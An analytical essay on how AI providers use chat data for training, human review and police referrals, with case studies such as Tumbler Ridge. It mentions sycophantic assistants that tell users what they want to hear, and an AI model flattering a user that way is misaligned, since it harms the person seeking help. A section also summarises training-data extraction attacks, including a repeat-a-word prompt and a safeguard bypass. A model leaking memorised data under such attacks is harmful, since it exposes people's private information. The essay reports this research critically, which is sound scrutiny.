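| Business accounts | No training by default (December 2026) | Not covered by the consumer training terms (August 2026) |

OpenAI and Anthropic differ on what opting out covers. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* promises only that new conversations will stay out of training once a user opts out, while Anthropic also promises to stop using earlier ones. So if the mother finds the setting the morning after she confides, opting out protects her more on Claude than on ChatGPT.

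Under the exception in the row on ratings, a user who has opted out may still hand over the entire conversation by clicking "thumbs down" on a callous reply. People have most reason to complain about a reply when the subject matters to them, so this exception could easily apply to intimate disclosures.

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), by Jennifer King, Kevin Klyman and colleagues at Stanford University, compared the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the data indefinitely. The policies set out what the companies allow themselves to do, which may be more than they actually do.

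In 2025 Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI let consumers opt out of model training, while Meta gave its American users no equivalent setting. Google's terms that year let it keep human-reviewed Gemini chats for up to three years, even if the user deleted them. Google and Microsoft excluded their workplace assistants from general model training by default.

#### Anthropic's change of policy

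Until 2025, Anthropic generally trained on consumer chats only if the user had opted in. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, records the reversal for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to companies' terms. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic presented the change as giving users a choice. It argued that training on their chats would improve Claude's reasoning and coding, and make Anthropic's systems for detecting harmful content less likely to flag harmless conversations.

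Existing users saw the choice in a pop-up window and had to make a selection after 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude. The setting was on by default, according to Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI*. A pop-up is much better notice than a sentence in a help page because every active user has to see it. But with the setting already on, a click could mean that a user agreed or only that she wanted to get back to her conversation.

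Whatever training setting the user selects, Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models its safety team uses to detect violations (*Is my data used for model training?*).

#### What businesses get

Businesses get some privacy protections by default that consumers have to request. OpenAI doesn't train on content from its business, education or healthcare workspaces unless the organisation chooses to share it. Anthropic left its commercial customers out of the 2025 change, and normally deletes what they send through its programming interface (API) within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* It can also agree to keep nothing, but since June 2026 it has kept prompts and replies from its most capable models for 30 days on every platform, as part of its safety work.

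The distinction is hard to justify by the sensitivity of the information. A company's sales figures stay out of training automatically, while the mother's confession stays out only if she finds the right setting. Businesses pay more and negotiate their terms, which explains the difference but doesn't justify it, because the norms of health care or legal advice don't depend on how much the speaker paid.

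A business account isn't a safer place to confide either, because under OpenAI's policy the administrators of a company's account may be able to read its employees' chats. If the mother used her work account, OpenAI would not train on her message by default, but her employer might read it.

### How a conversation becomes training data

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. In post-training, developers use people's judgments to make it more useful and safer. In Anthropic's description, the model writes several responses to a prompt and human reviewers evaluate them. Real conversations are valuable at this stage because they include badly worded and desperate questions that a paid tester might not invent.

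The provider first selects conversations for training, excluding those from users who have opted out. It then tries to remove identifying details. OpenAI uses a model called Privacy Filter for this. Anthropic detaches each chat from the user's ID before anyone reviews it and uses software to filter or obscure sensitive data, according to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*.

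Reviewers then read the conversation and rate the replies. In a common method, software turns their ratings into a score for each reply. Writing r_A and r_B for the scores of replies A and B, it assumes that:

> probability that a reviewer prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If replies A and B have equal scores, the probability that a reviewer prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is about 73%. The software adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit reviewers' choices. The developer then trains the model further (fine-tuning) so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

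With this method, the model mostly learns how to answer someone like the mother. Her own words serve as the question, and the main loss of privacy is that a stranger reads them. A developer can also train a model directly on the text of conversations, in which case the model may learn some of her wording. OpenAI says it may use people's content to train its models, which is broad enough to cover either method.

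#### The contractors of Project Lily

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, September 2026) reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes in full. Their ratings were meant to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and to stop it from presenting itself as human. The contractors didn't see usernames. OpenAI told Cox that it tries to remove personal information first, but that sensitive details can get through. One person who worked with the prompts doubted that users imagined "some contractor somewhere" analyzing their conversations.

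*Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) says that reviewers could also see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, which sometimes showed what the person had used ChatGPT for before and where they might live. This undermines much of the protection from hiding the username. For example, a contractor rating a pasta recipe might learn that the user is a mother in a particular city who has started drinking again. The summary may help reviewers judge personalized replies, but it also attaches information from other contexts to a conversation that didn't need it.

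Other companies besides OpenAI use human review. Anthropic confirmed that it does so for users whose training setting is on, and Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats.

404 Media, which published Cox's report, asked OpenAI where it told users about human readers. OpenAI didn't answer until after publication, when it pointed to a help page. OpenAI now states in its help pages that authorized staff and service providers may read content to improve its models unless the user has opted out. It adds: "Please do not enter sensitive information that you would not want reviewed or used." The mother would have to find and read this warning before confiding in a product that invites questions about anything.

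European law may require more. Constantin cites a September 2025 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, *EDPS v SRB*, on the duty to tell people who will receive their data. The duty applies when an organisation collects the data, whether or not the recipient could identify anyone from it. On Constantin's reading, OpenAI can't justify not telling users that contractors receive their data by arguing that the contractors saw no names.

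#### The lawsuits

Later that September, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI, a lawsuit on behalf of a larger group that a judge had yet to decide whether they could represent. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* summarizes the complaint as alleging that OpenAI misled users about how private their conversations were, because "strangers" at outside companies reviewed millions of them without the users' consent.

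OpenAI confirms on its help pages that outside service providers may read chats to improve its models. The number of conversations is an allegation, as are the claims that people did not consent and that OpenAI misled them. Consent may depend on whether a default setting and a help page were enough.

A second proposed class action followed in October, alleging that OpenAI took sensitive data from millions of child users without valid consent and trained its models on it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*.

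### Why removing names may not hide a person

Software can find a phone number or an email address fairly easily because these have a fixed form. A life story has no fixed form, and ordinary facts can identify someone in combination. Suppose a longer version of the mother's conversation names her child's school, which has 400 mothers. She mentions that she is a nurse, as perhaps one in 20 of them is, and that she separated from her husband this year, which might also be true of one in 20. If these facts are unrelated, the expected number of mothers who match is:

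> 400 × 1/20 × 1/20 = 1

A filter could remove her name, address and date of birth without changing this result. It could also remove the school and the job, but each deletion would make the conversation less useful for judging whether the assistant gave good advice. OpenAI acknowledges that its Privacy Filter can miss unusual identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context.

In 2006, the internet company AOL published searches by about 650,000 people, with a number in place of each name. Reporters at *The New York Times* soon traced one number to a 62-year-old widow in Georgia through searches that mentioned her town and people with her surname. Conversations with assistants are usually more revealing than searches because people explain their circumstances in whole sentences.

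An outside contractor probably wouldn't recognize the mother. The danger is greater if the text reaches someone who already knows part of her story, such as her former husband or a colleague. That person could also recognize her child, who never used the assistant and can't opt out.

### Whether a model can repeat a confession

A trained model doesn't contain a searchable file of conversations. Anthropic explains that models learn general patterns and don't draw on the original data after training. This is a fair description of how they normally work, but models also memorize some passages, and researchers have got them to reproduce the text.

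In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They picked out passages to which the model assigned unusually high probability and checked them against its training data. Hundreds were word-for-word copies, some containing names, phone numbers and online chats. Some appeared in only one training document, so a model can memorize a passage that hasn't been widely copied.

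Milad Nasr and colleagues later attacked ChatGPT in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). They asked it to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. After a while it stopped repeating the word and sometimes produced text from its training data. For about $200 they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages. OpenAI's safety training had made the memorized text hard to see in normal use but had not removed it from the model.

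More recent models still memorize training text. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed Ahmed, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues recovered about three-quarters of the first Harry Potter novel, nearly word for word, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They recovered almost all of it from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards.

But famous books appear many times in training data, so they are much easier to memorize than a chat that appears once. None of these three experiments recovered a private conversation with an assistant. The closest precedent is Lee Luda, a Korean chatbot trained on messages from the KakaoTalk app. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, write that critics accused the chatbot of leaking people's addresses and bank account details.

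The chance that a stranger will extract the mother's confession therefore seems small, probably much smaller than the chance that a reviewer will read it. But the risk of extraction is harder to undo. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* says that data stays in models the company has already trained, even after a user turns training off. Anthropic also warns that people's rights to have their personal data deleted are limited for training data.

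### Whether people use the opt-out

People have to know about an opt-out setting and be able to find it before a provider can claim that those who haven't used it have consented. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues tested the effect of showing people the setting when it becomes relevant.

Researchers built a simulated version of ChatGPT and gave ten computer science students ordinary tasks, such as drafting emails and summarizing text. The materials contained sensitive details, but the researchers didn't tell the students that the study was about privacy. Each student completed one session with the plain interface and another, one to four days later, with a privacy panel.

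The panel appeared when a student tried to send a message containing a name, email address, phone number, physical address, social security number or date of birth. It let the student remove each detail, replace it with a fake one or make it more general, for example by reducing a date of birth to the year. It also had shortcuts to ChatGPT's settings for memory and for opting out of training.

The students focused on their tasks and showed little concern for privacy when they worked without the panel. With it, they took more steps to protect the information, became more aware of the training opt-out and used it more. This suggests that leaving the default unchanged is weak evidence of agreement, since the same people behaved differently once they could see the choice.

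The study was small, and its participants knew more about computers than most people do. Every student used the plain interface first, so some of the change could have come from practice. The students also worked with information supplied by the tasks, and they may have cared less about it than about their own.

The researchers designed the panel to ignore health and financial details, to see whether students would protect these themselves. A product that worked the same way wouldn't flag the mother's message, because "I've started drinking again" contains no name or number. A better warning would have to detect the subject of a conversation as well as the identifiers in it.

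### Patient cases and the four questions

Medicine is the nearest established comparison, because doctors also learn from what patients disclose. US privacy law lets a hospital use patients' records to teach students without asking each patient, and even the stricter rules for psychotherapy notes allow their use in the supervised training of student therapists. Without such cases, new doctors would treat patients with only textbooks to guide them. It isn't obvious why an AI provider may not show a reviewer a user's account of a relapse if a therapist may discuss a patient's relapse with a trainee.

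A medical student, however, works under supervision in the institution that treats the patient and shares its duty of confidentiality. OpenAI's service providers have confidentiality obligations only through their arrangements with OpenAI, and the mother has no licensing board to complain to if one of them discloses her information. The norms are stricter when teaching goes beyond the institution. Medical journals generally require written consent before they publish a case in which somebody could recognize the patient. A model that has memorized any of the case is more like a journal than a classroom, because hundreds of millions of people use it.

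The mother's other possible confidants could share less. A priest couldn't show her confession to a trainee, even with her name removed. A lawyer may discuss a hypothetical version of her case only if listeners couldn't work out who she is. Whether her confidant would have passed this on therefore depends on who the confidant was, but none of them would give the full text to an outside company by default.

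The providers' strongest argument is that training serves the purpose for which she spoke. She wanted good advice, and earlier users' conversations helped make the advice better. Reducing sycophancy is particularly valuable to someone in her position, because a sycophantic assistant might tell her that one drink before the school run is nothing to worry about. Reviewers can correct that habit only if they see conversations in which it appears. But training on her message can't improve the reply she has already received, and the provider could learn a good deal from the conversations of people who volunteer theirs.

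The gains from training go to future users and to the provider, which sells a better product. The mother and her child bear the risk of exposure but benefit no more than a user who opted out. Other research on patients raises a similar problem, which researchers usually address by asking permission.

If people knew what happens to their chats, some would probably leave the assistant and others would willingly contribute their data, but it is uncertain how many would stop confiding. Five participants in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* were more willing to accept secondary uses that had a collective purpose and weren't tied to their identity, and one would have shared more "if I can contribute to science". The same study cites a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, in which 60% of respondents would rather have an AI than a person read them a sensitive document if the tool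 neither saved nor shared the images. Among disabled respondents, only 17% would prefer the AI if a technology company received the images. In the vignettes of Tran and colleagues, not being told had the largest effect on how people rated the sharing of their chats.

The answers favor asking first. A provider could leave training off until the user turns it on, and explain in the sentence offering that choice that people outside the company may read the conversation. The main objection is that few users would turn it on, and those who did might not resemble everyone else. If lonely or frightened people rarely volunteered, the assistant might get worse at helping them. That is a real drawback, but providers could reduce it by paying volunteers or by asking at the end of a conversation whether reviewers may read it. A provider that leaves training on by default because most people wouldn't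 agree to turn it on can hardly claim that they have consented.

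## Safety review and reports to the police

A user who opts out of training is still subject to safety review, in which software scans conversations for dangerous use and staff read some of those it flags. Safety review can harm a user more immediately than training can, because it may lead to a report to the police. It also has a better precedent in older professions than training does. A therapist can't sell a patient's confession, but in many states she must act on a patient's serious threat to somebody else.

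### From a flag to a report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company reviews users' activity. Automated tools scan what users type and how they behave. These tools include classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as "threat" and "no threat", and hash matching, which compares uploaded files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material. When a conversation is flagged, trained reviewers read it with the surrounding messages and consider any pattern in the user's earlier behavior. They may dismiss the flag, escalate the case or decide that the user broke the rules.

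OpenAI bans the account of anyone who uses ChatGPT to plan violence. It may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones, and the person can appeal. Anthropic can warn, suspend or ban users, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). It banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and received about 35,000 appeals. OpenAI has since announced milder measures, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone appears to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats.

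Staff investigate a few cases more thoroughly and rate the risk. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult judgments. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

The Chinese technology site IT之家, citing *USA Today*, describes a Florida case in *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). A 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and in May 2026 federal agents gave the county sheriff two months of his messages. Deputies found the woman safe. She had saved screenshots of threatening messages he had sent her directly. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation.

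The referral seems justified, and because of the woman's screenshots, the police didn't have to rely on the chats alone. But the file contained only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. In other cases, that omission could mislead an officer, because "yes, with a knife" could answer a question about a plan or one about the plot of a novel.

#### Self-harm and trusted contacts

OpenAI handles suicide risk differently. It said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it was "currently" not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. ChatGPT instead directs people to crisis lines. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get an alert if reviewers see signs of acute distress.

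Adults can nominate another adult to receive a similar alert, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). The nominee has a week to accept. If software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Reviewers then read the exchange, aiming to finish within an hour. If they also see a serious risk, OpenAI sends the contact a short message explaining that self-harm came up and suggesting a check-in. The message contains no details or transcripts.

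This flow is well designed by the standards of contextual integrity. The user chose the recipient in advance, the recipient agreed to the role, and the alert contains only what a friend needs in order to call. But the people most at risk may have nobody to nominate, or may never open the setting.

### How the providers' rules compare

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats to others | Notifies police of an imminent and credible risk | May disclose information in an emergency that could cause imminent physical harm or death | May disclose information to a government agency to prevent death or serious physical harm |
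| Self-harm | Crisis lines; alerts to parents or a trusted contact; no police referrals under its 2025 rule | Separate protocol; a banner with helplines | Lists suicide prevention among the emergencies in which it may disclose |
| When the user is in danger or dangerous | May end chats fixated on violence | Claude should not end a chat if someone may be at imminent risk | No comparable rule in its disclosure policy |

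Google's entries come from its general policy on government requests, which also covers products such as Gmail. The policy explains when Google may hand over information, but not how it searches Gemini conversations for threats. Google's policy and Anthropic's policy on government requests have similar exceptions for emergencies, but neither exception commits the company to calling the police.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules on ending a conversation reflect different worries. Anthropic lets Claude leave persistently abusive chats, but not when users might be about to harm themselves or others, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations*. A person in that state may have nobody else to talk to. OpenAI's newer rule makes more sense if the conversation is reinforcing the user's fixation. Both rules could be right for different users, but the software has to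 distinguish between them.

OpenAI's rules also allow some police reports about suicide. *Closing the Reporting Gap*, by the law student Van Dort, quotes OpenAI's January 2026 policy on government requests, which permits disclosure to prevent "danger of death or serious physical injury to a person". That includes a suicidal user. OpenAI does not report these cases to the police, but its policy would allow it to, and it can change the practice because it describes it only as what it "currently" does.

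Users cannot tell from any of these standards which conversations would be reported to the police. OpenAI's account of its procedure mentions "structured criteria" for rating risk but does not list them. The consultant Markus Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, makes the same complaint about Anthropic, writing that it reported two conversations to the police within six weeks without having published a threshold for doing so. Providers have a reason for some secrecy, since a detailed list would help a dangerous user avoid detection. But therapists work under published statutes, and a provider could describe the kinds of cases it refers to the police without revealing how its software finds them.

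### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. The company's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), confirmed the main events in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February. An automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". Van Rootselaar opened a second account,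 which got past OpenAI's system for catching banned users. The company found that account only after her name became public, and then referred it to the police.

*The Wall Street Journal* reported that about a dozen employees had reviewed the conversations, which described scenarios involving gun violence. Mother Jones recounts in *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) that some members of the safety team urged the company to alert the authorities. OpenAI has acknowledged that it considered a referral, but told CBS News that it had concluded the account posed no credible risk of serious physical harm.

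Plaintiffs in later lawsuits allege that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but were overruled by Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and denied that public relations played any part. No court has ruled on the allegations.

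#### The letter of 26 February

O'Leary wrote the letter two days after Solomon and other ministers questioned the company in Ottawa. She explained that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user may be about to commit violence without having discussed a target, a method and a time. Under the newer criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June. She dated OpenAI's work with outside experts on the criteria to "several months ago", so the company seems to have started loosening them before the shooting.

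O'Leary also promised the Canadian government:

- a direct point of contact with Canadian police
- better detection of banned users who open new accounts
- periodic checks of the thresholds that the automated systems use
- referrals to local sources of help for users in distress

The word "imminent" may have mattered more than any of these. The shooting happened eight months after the ban, so a reviewer who correctly foresaw it could still have concluded in June that it was not imminent. A standard that requires imminence works for a bomb threat for tomorrow morning, but not for someone whose interest in violence is growing slowly. Dropping the requirement would mean reporting many people who will never hurt anyone.

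A ban stops OpenAI's product from contributing to a crime, at least until the user opens another account, but it doesn't alert people who might be able to help, such as a parent, a doctor or the police, that the user may be dangerous. Nobody knows whether a police visit in June would have prevented the killings.

#### The political response and the lawsuits

David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the changes "cold comfort". He argued that companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", especially when they face no consequences for missing them (Osman, 2026, *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols*). Taylor Owen, a member of the government's expert panel on online safety, objected to using the threat of regulation to make companies regulate themselves.

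In June the federal government introduced Bill C-34, which would give chatbot companies a duty to act "responsibly" and require protocols for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence, The Canadian Press reported in *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, welcomed the bill but thought it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The bill had not become law by October, when the justice minister tabled a statement on how it might affect constitutional rights. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists protection against unreasonable search among those rights.

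The parents of a badly wounded girl sued OpenAI in British Columbia in March (Fortune, 2026). Families of seven victims sued in April, the month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town for not alerting the police. In September, another 30 people who had been at the school sued in San Francisco. Eby blamed OpenAI for these suits because it had left mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The provincial government has since sued too. The plaintiffs accuse the company of negligence, so the courts may have to decide whether a provider owes any duty to people its users threaten.

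### A hundred threats among 100 million users

If providers responded to Tumbler Ridge by reporting every conversation their software flags, most of the people they reported could be planning no violence, even with a very accurate detector. Suppose an assistant has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning to hurt someone, and the detector catches 99% of the real threats and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 99 people who were planning violence and about 100,000 who were not.

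The detector finds 99 of the 100 threats. It also flags 0.1% of the other 99,999,900 users, or about 100,000 people. The chance that a flagged user is a real threat is therefore:

> 99 / (99 + 100,000) ≈ 0.1%

About one flag in a thousand identifies a real threat, even though the detector misjudges only a very small share of users. Real threats are so rare that even a tiny error rate among harmless users produces far more false flags than correct ones. This is known as the base rate problem.

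The 100,000 are not a random sample of users either. They are likely to include crime novelists, people who make dark jokes, abuse victims describing what somebody did to them, and people horrified by their own obsessive thoughts of violence. Some need help, so a flag may still be a reason for the assistant to respond with care even when the person flagged is not dangerous.

#### What human reviewers change

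If each review takes ten minutes, reading all the flagged conversations takes nearly 17,000 hours, roughly a year's work for eight people. How much good the reviewers do depends on the standard they apply, and the table shows three hypothetical standards. A strict one might require a named target, a method and a time, while a loose one might require only a worrying pattern.

| Reviewers' standard | Share of real threats they refer | Share of false flags they refer | Real threats reported | Harmless users reported | Real threats missed |
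|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 0.05% | 59 | 50 | 41 |
| Moderate | 90% | 1% | 89 | 1,000 | 11 |
| Loose | 97% | 5% | 96 | 5,000 | 4 |

Human review greatly increases the share of reports that concern a real threat, to more than half under the strict standard. But under that standard, reviewers miss 40 of the 99 threats that the software found, and the software itself missed one. Under the loose standard, reviewers catch seven more threats than under the moderate one, but they also report 4,000 more harmless people to the police, or about 570 for each extra threat.

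Whether that is worth it depends on what the threats are and what happens after a report. Many people would accept 4,000 conversations with a careful officer if each of the seven threats would otherwise have become a school shooting, but not if most would have led to no violence, or if armed police break down doors. The table also classifies people as either threats or harmless, but a person's intentions can change, sometimes because of how others respond.

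OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. Rijo points out that the company gave no baseline for comparison. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users a year earlier, so that is roughly one referral for every four million users. This suggests a fairly strict standard, but the total alone isn't enough to tell how many referrals were right or how many threats OpenAI missed. OpenAI plans to publish regular safety reports from early 2027. These would be much more useful if they included the number of conversations reviewed, what police found after a referral, and cases where reviewers cleared a user who later hurt someone.

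### Why a therapist's duty does not simply carry over

The duty to warn that began with *Tarasoff* requires a therapist to make a similar judgment, but people who see a therapist about violent urges are more likely to be dangerous than people who use a chatbot. Suppose one in every 1,000 patients at a group of clinics is a real threat. A detector with the same accuracy, applied to 100,000 of these patients, would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag about 100. About half of its warnings would be right, compared with one in a thousand for the assistant.

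A therapist also knows the patient. She has probably heard him exaggerate before, and she can ask whether he owns a gun, whether he has followed the woman home and what has stopped him. If she is still unsure, she can see him again the next day or arrange a hospital admission. A provider's reviewer reads a stranger's words and usually has to choose between doing nothing, banning the account and calling the police.

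The reviewer has some advantages. Users may tell an assistant things they hide from a therapist, and the record is exact and may cover months. A provider could also have the assistant ask the missing questions. But an assistant that asks "Do you have a weapon?" on behalf of a reviewer is gathering evidence while appearing to offer support. A therapist can explain the limits of confidentiality before asking the same question, and the assistant would have to do so too.

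The therapist is personally accountable for her decision because a licensing board can discipline her and the victim's family can sue her. Reviewers are anonymous employees whom the user can't question. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, complained to Bond that only those who profit from the technology examine the companies' safety systems. The Tumbler Ridge suits may make the company itself more accountable, though only after a disaster and mainly for reporting too little.

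The comparison with therapy supports reporting a specific, serious threat that the provider's reviewer finds credible, because a therapist would not keep that secret either. It gives much less support to scanning everyone's conversations for such threats, because no outsider listens to every therapy session in case a patient says something alarming. The best defense of scanning is that nobody at the company would otherwise learn of the threat, and that the assistant might help the user carry it out. This defense is strongest for requests for practical help with violence and weakest for descriptions of ugly feelings.

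### Whether the law should require reports

US law lets providers report threats but does not require it. The Stored Communications Act generally bars companies that carry or store people's messages from disclosing the contents. A company may disclose them if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. In December 2026 a federal judge who ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge logs found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). If the Act doesn't apply, a provider's own policy becomes one of the main limits on what it may tell the police.

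The European Union is stricter. Article 18 of its Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to notify the authorities promptly if they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is less clear whether a private conversation with an assistant counts as hosted content.

#### The tipline model

Van Dort proposes a United States law for reporting threats, modelled on the one for child sexual abuse material. Under the existing law, providers that learn of such material must report it to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children runs. The center passes reports to the police. The largest providers face fines of up to $850,000 for failing to report, and more for repeated failures. The law does not require providers to search for the material. Under Van Dort's proposal, providers would send flagged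 content to a similar tipline, where independent experts would decide whether to involve the police.

This would take the decision away from a company that may worry about its reputation or about losing users. Experts who saw cases from every provider would also gain experience that no single company has, and could apply one standard to every case. In the Tumbler Ridge case, outsiders would at least have looked at the conversations.

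But the two kinds of report are very different. OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, according to its *Trust & transparency*. Software can match a known illegal image very accurately, and possessing the image is itself the offence, whereas a sentence about killing someone may be a plan, a lyric or a bad joke. If providers had to send everything their software flagged, the tipline in the invented example would receive 100,000 private conversations that no person had checked, nearly all of them from harmless people.

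Fines could make this worse. If a provider is fined for failing to report but not for reporting too much, it will refer anyone who might conceivably be dangerous. Providers might also report too little if the duty begins only when they learn of a threat, since they could avoid it by not looking. A legislature could respond by requiring providers to scan conversations, but a government-mandated search is much harder to defend under constitutional limits on searches than a voluntary one.

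#### Police visits and silence

Needless police visits can do serious harm. OpenAI told *The Globe and Mail* that officers who arrive unannounced could distress a young person, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* by Edelson PC, the plaintiffs' law firm. The argument is a good one, even though OpenAI has an interest in making it. Van Dort also warns that the arrival of police can startle people and escalate a situation. The risk is greatest for people who are psychotic or suicidal, or who have reason to fear the police.

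Disclosures of suicidal thoughts need a different rule. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. ABC7 Bay Area, in *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025), put that at about 1.2 million people. No police force could visit them all, and many would be worse off if it did. A trusted contact or a crisis line is a better recipient than the police, because the purpose is to help the speaker.

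Reporting may also lead people to stop confiding in assistants. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes many users' anger when they learned in 2025 that OpenAI might call the police, but their anger doesn't show that anyone stopped confiding. Better evidence comes from the Maryland clinic where disclosures of child abuse stopped once psychiatrists had to report them. Most users of an assistant have much less reason than those patients to expect a report, so narrow reporting probably deters few of them, though frequent and well-publicized police visits might deter many.

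Deterring some disclosures would do little harm. If a man stops asking an assistant how to ambush his former girlfriend, he loses its help, although the police also lose a warning. The harm is greater when a frightened teenager doesn't admit to violent thoughts that a calm reply might have helped with. Van Rootselaar returned to ChatGPT after her ban, so not everyone is easily deterred.

A limited duty to report is easier to justify than either full discretion or automatic reports. It could apply once a human reviewer has concluded that a user seriously threatens other people, even if an attack does not seem imminent. The report would go to independent experts, who would see only the relevant messages and the replies to them. The law would protect honest mistakes, whether in reporting or in failing to report, and require figures on both. Whether such a duty would have led to a report in the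 Tumbler Ridge case depends on facts still in dispute. The company says it concluded that the account posed no credible risk, but the plaintiffs allege that its investigators did find a credible threat, in which case the duty would have applied. Van Dort concedes that a reporting law may not resolve cases where the threat is unclear.

### Studying use without reading individuals' chats

Providers also need to know how people misuse their products in general, which doesn't require a report on anybody. Anthropic built a system called Clio for this purpose, which Alex Tamkin, Miles McCain and colleagues described in *Clio: Privacy-Preserving Insights into Real-World AI Use* (2024). It works in four steps:

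1. A language model summarizes each conversation, with instructions to leave out identifying details.
2. Software groups similar summaries together.
3. A model gives each group a title and description, again without private details, and Clio discards groups that come from too few users.
4. Clio arranges the remaining groups into broader topics, which analysts can browse.

An analyst using Clio might learn that many people ask about drinking while caring for children, without seeing the message from the mother in the example disclosure. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam, and to find harmless conversations that its classifiers had wrongly flagged. Finding these errors could reduce the 100,000 in the invented example before any reviewer reads them.

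Clio can't replace safety review. It hides small groups to protect privacy, and 100 dangerous people among 100 million users may be one of them. Its descriptions also depend on a model's summaries, which can be wrong or include an identifying detail. Even a description with no names can harm a group, for instance if an insurer learns that people in a certain job often ask about relapse.

Privacy also depends on how the company sets up Clio. For safety investigations, Anthropic has run a version whose results authorized staff can link back to individual accounts. This may be sensible for finding organized abuse, but it is no longer purely aggregate research. Even the ordinary version is a secondary use of every conversation in the sample, though a mild one if no person sees the text.

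### What the example disclosure would trigger

Under OpenAI's published rules, the mother's message about her drinking and the drive to school would probably not lead to a report. She describes something she has already done, and she doesn't threaten anyone. A classifier might flag the message because it mentions a child in danger. If it did, a reviewer would read the message and most likely dismiss it. She would probably never learn that anyone had read it.

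A therapist might have to report the same facts to child welfare officials. A provider generally has no such duty, since lists of mandated reporters mostly name professions that work with children or patients. Texas, however, requires everyone to report, so a reviewer there who read her message might have a legal duty that isn't in the company's procedure.

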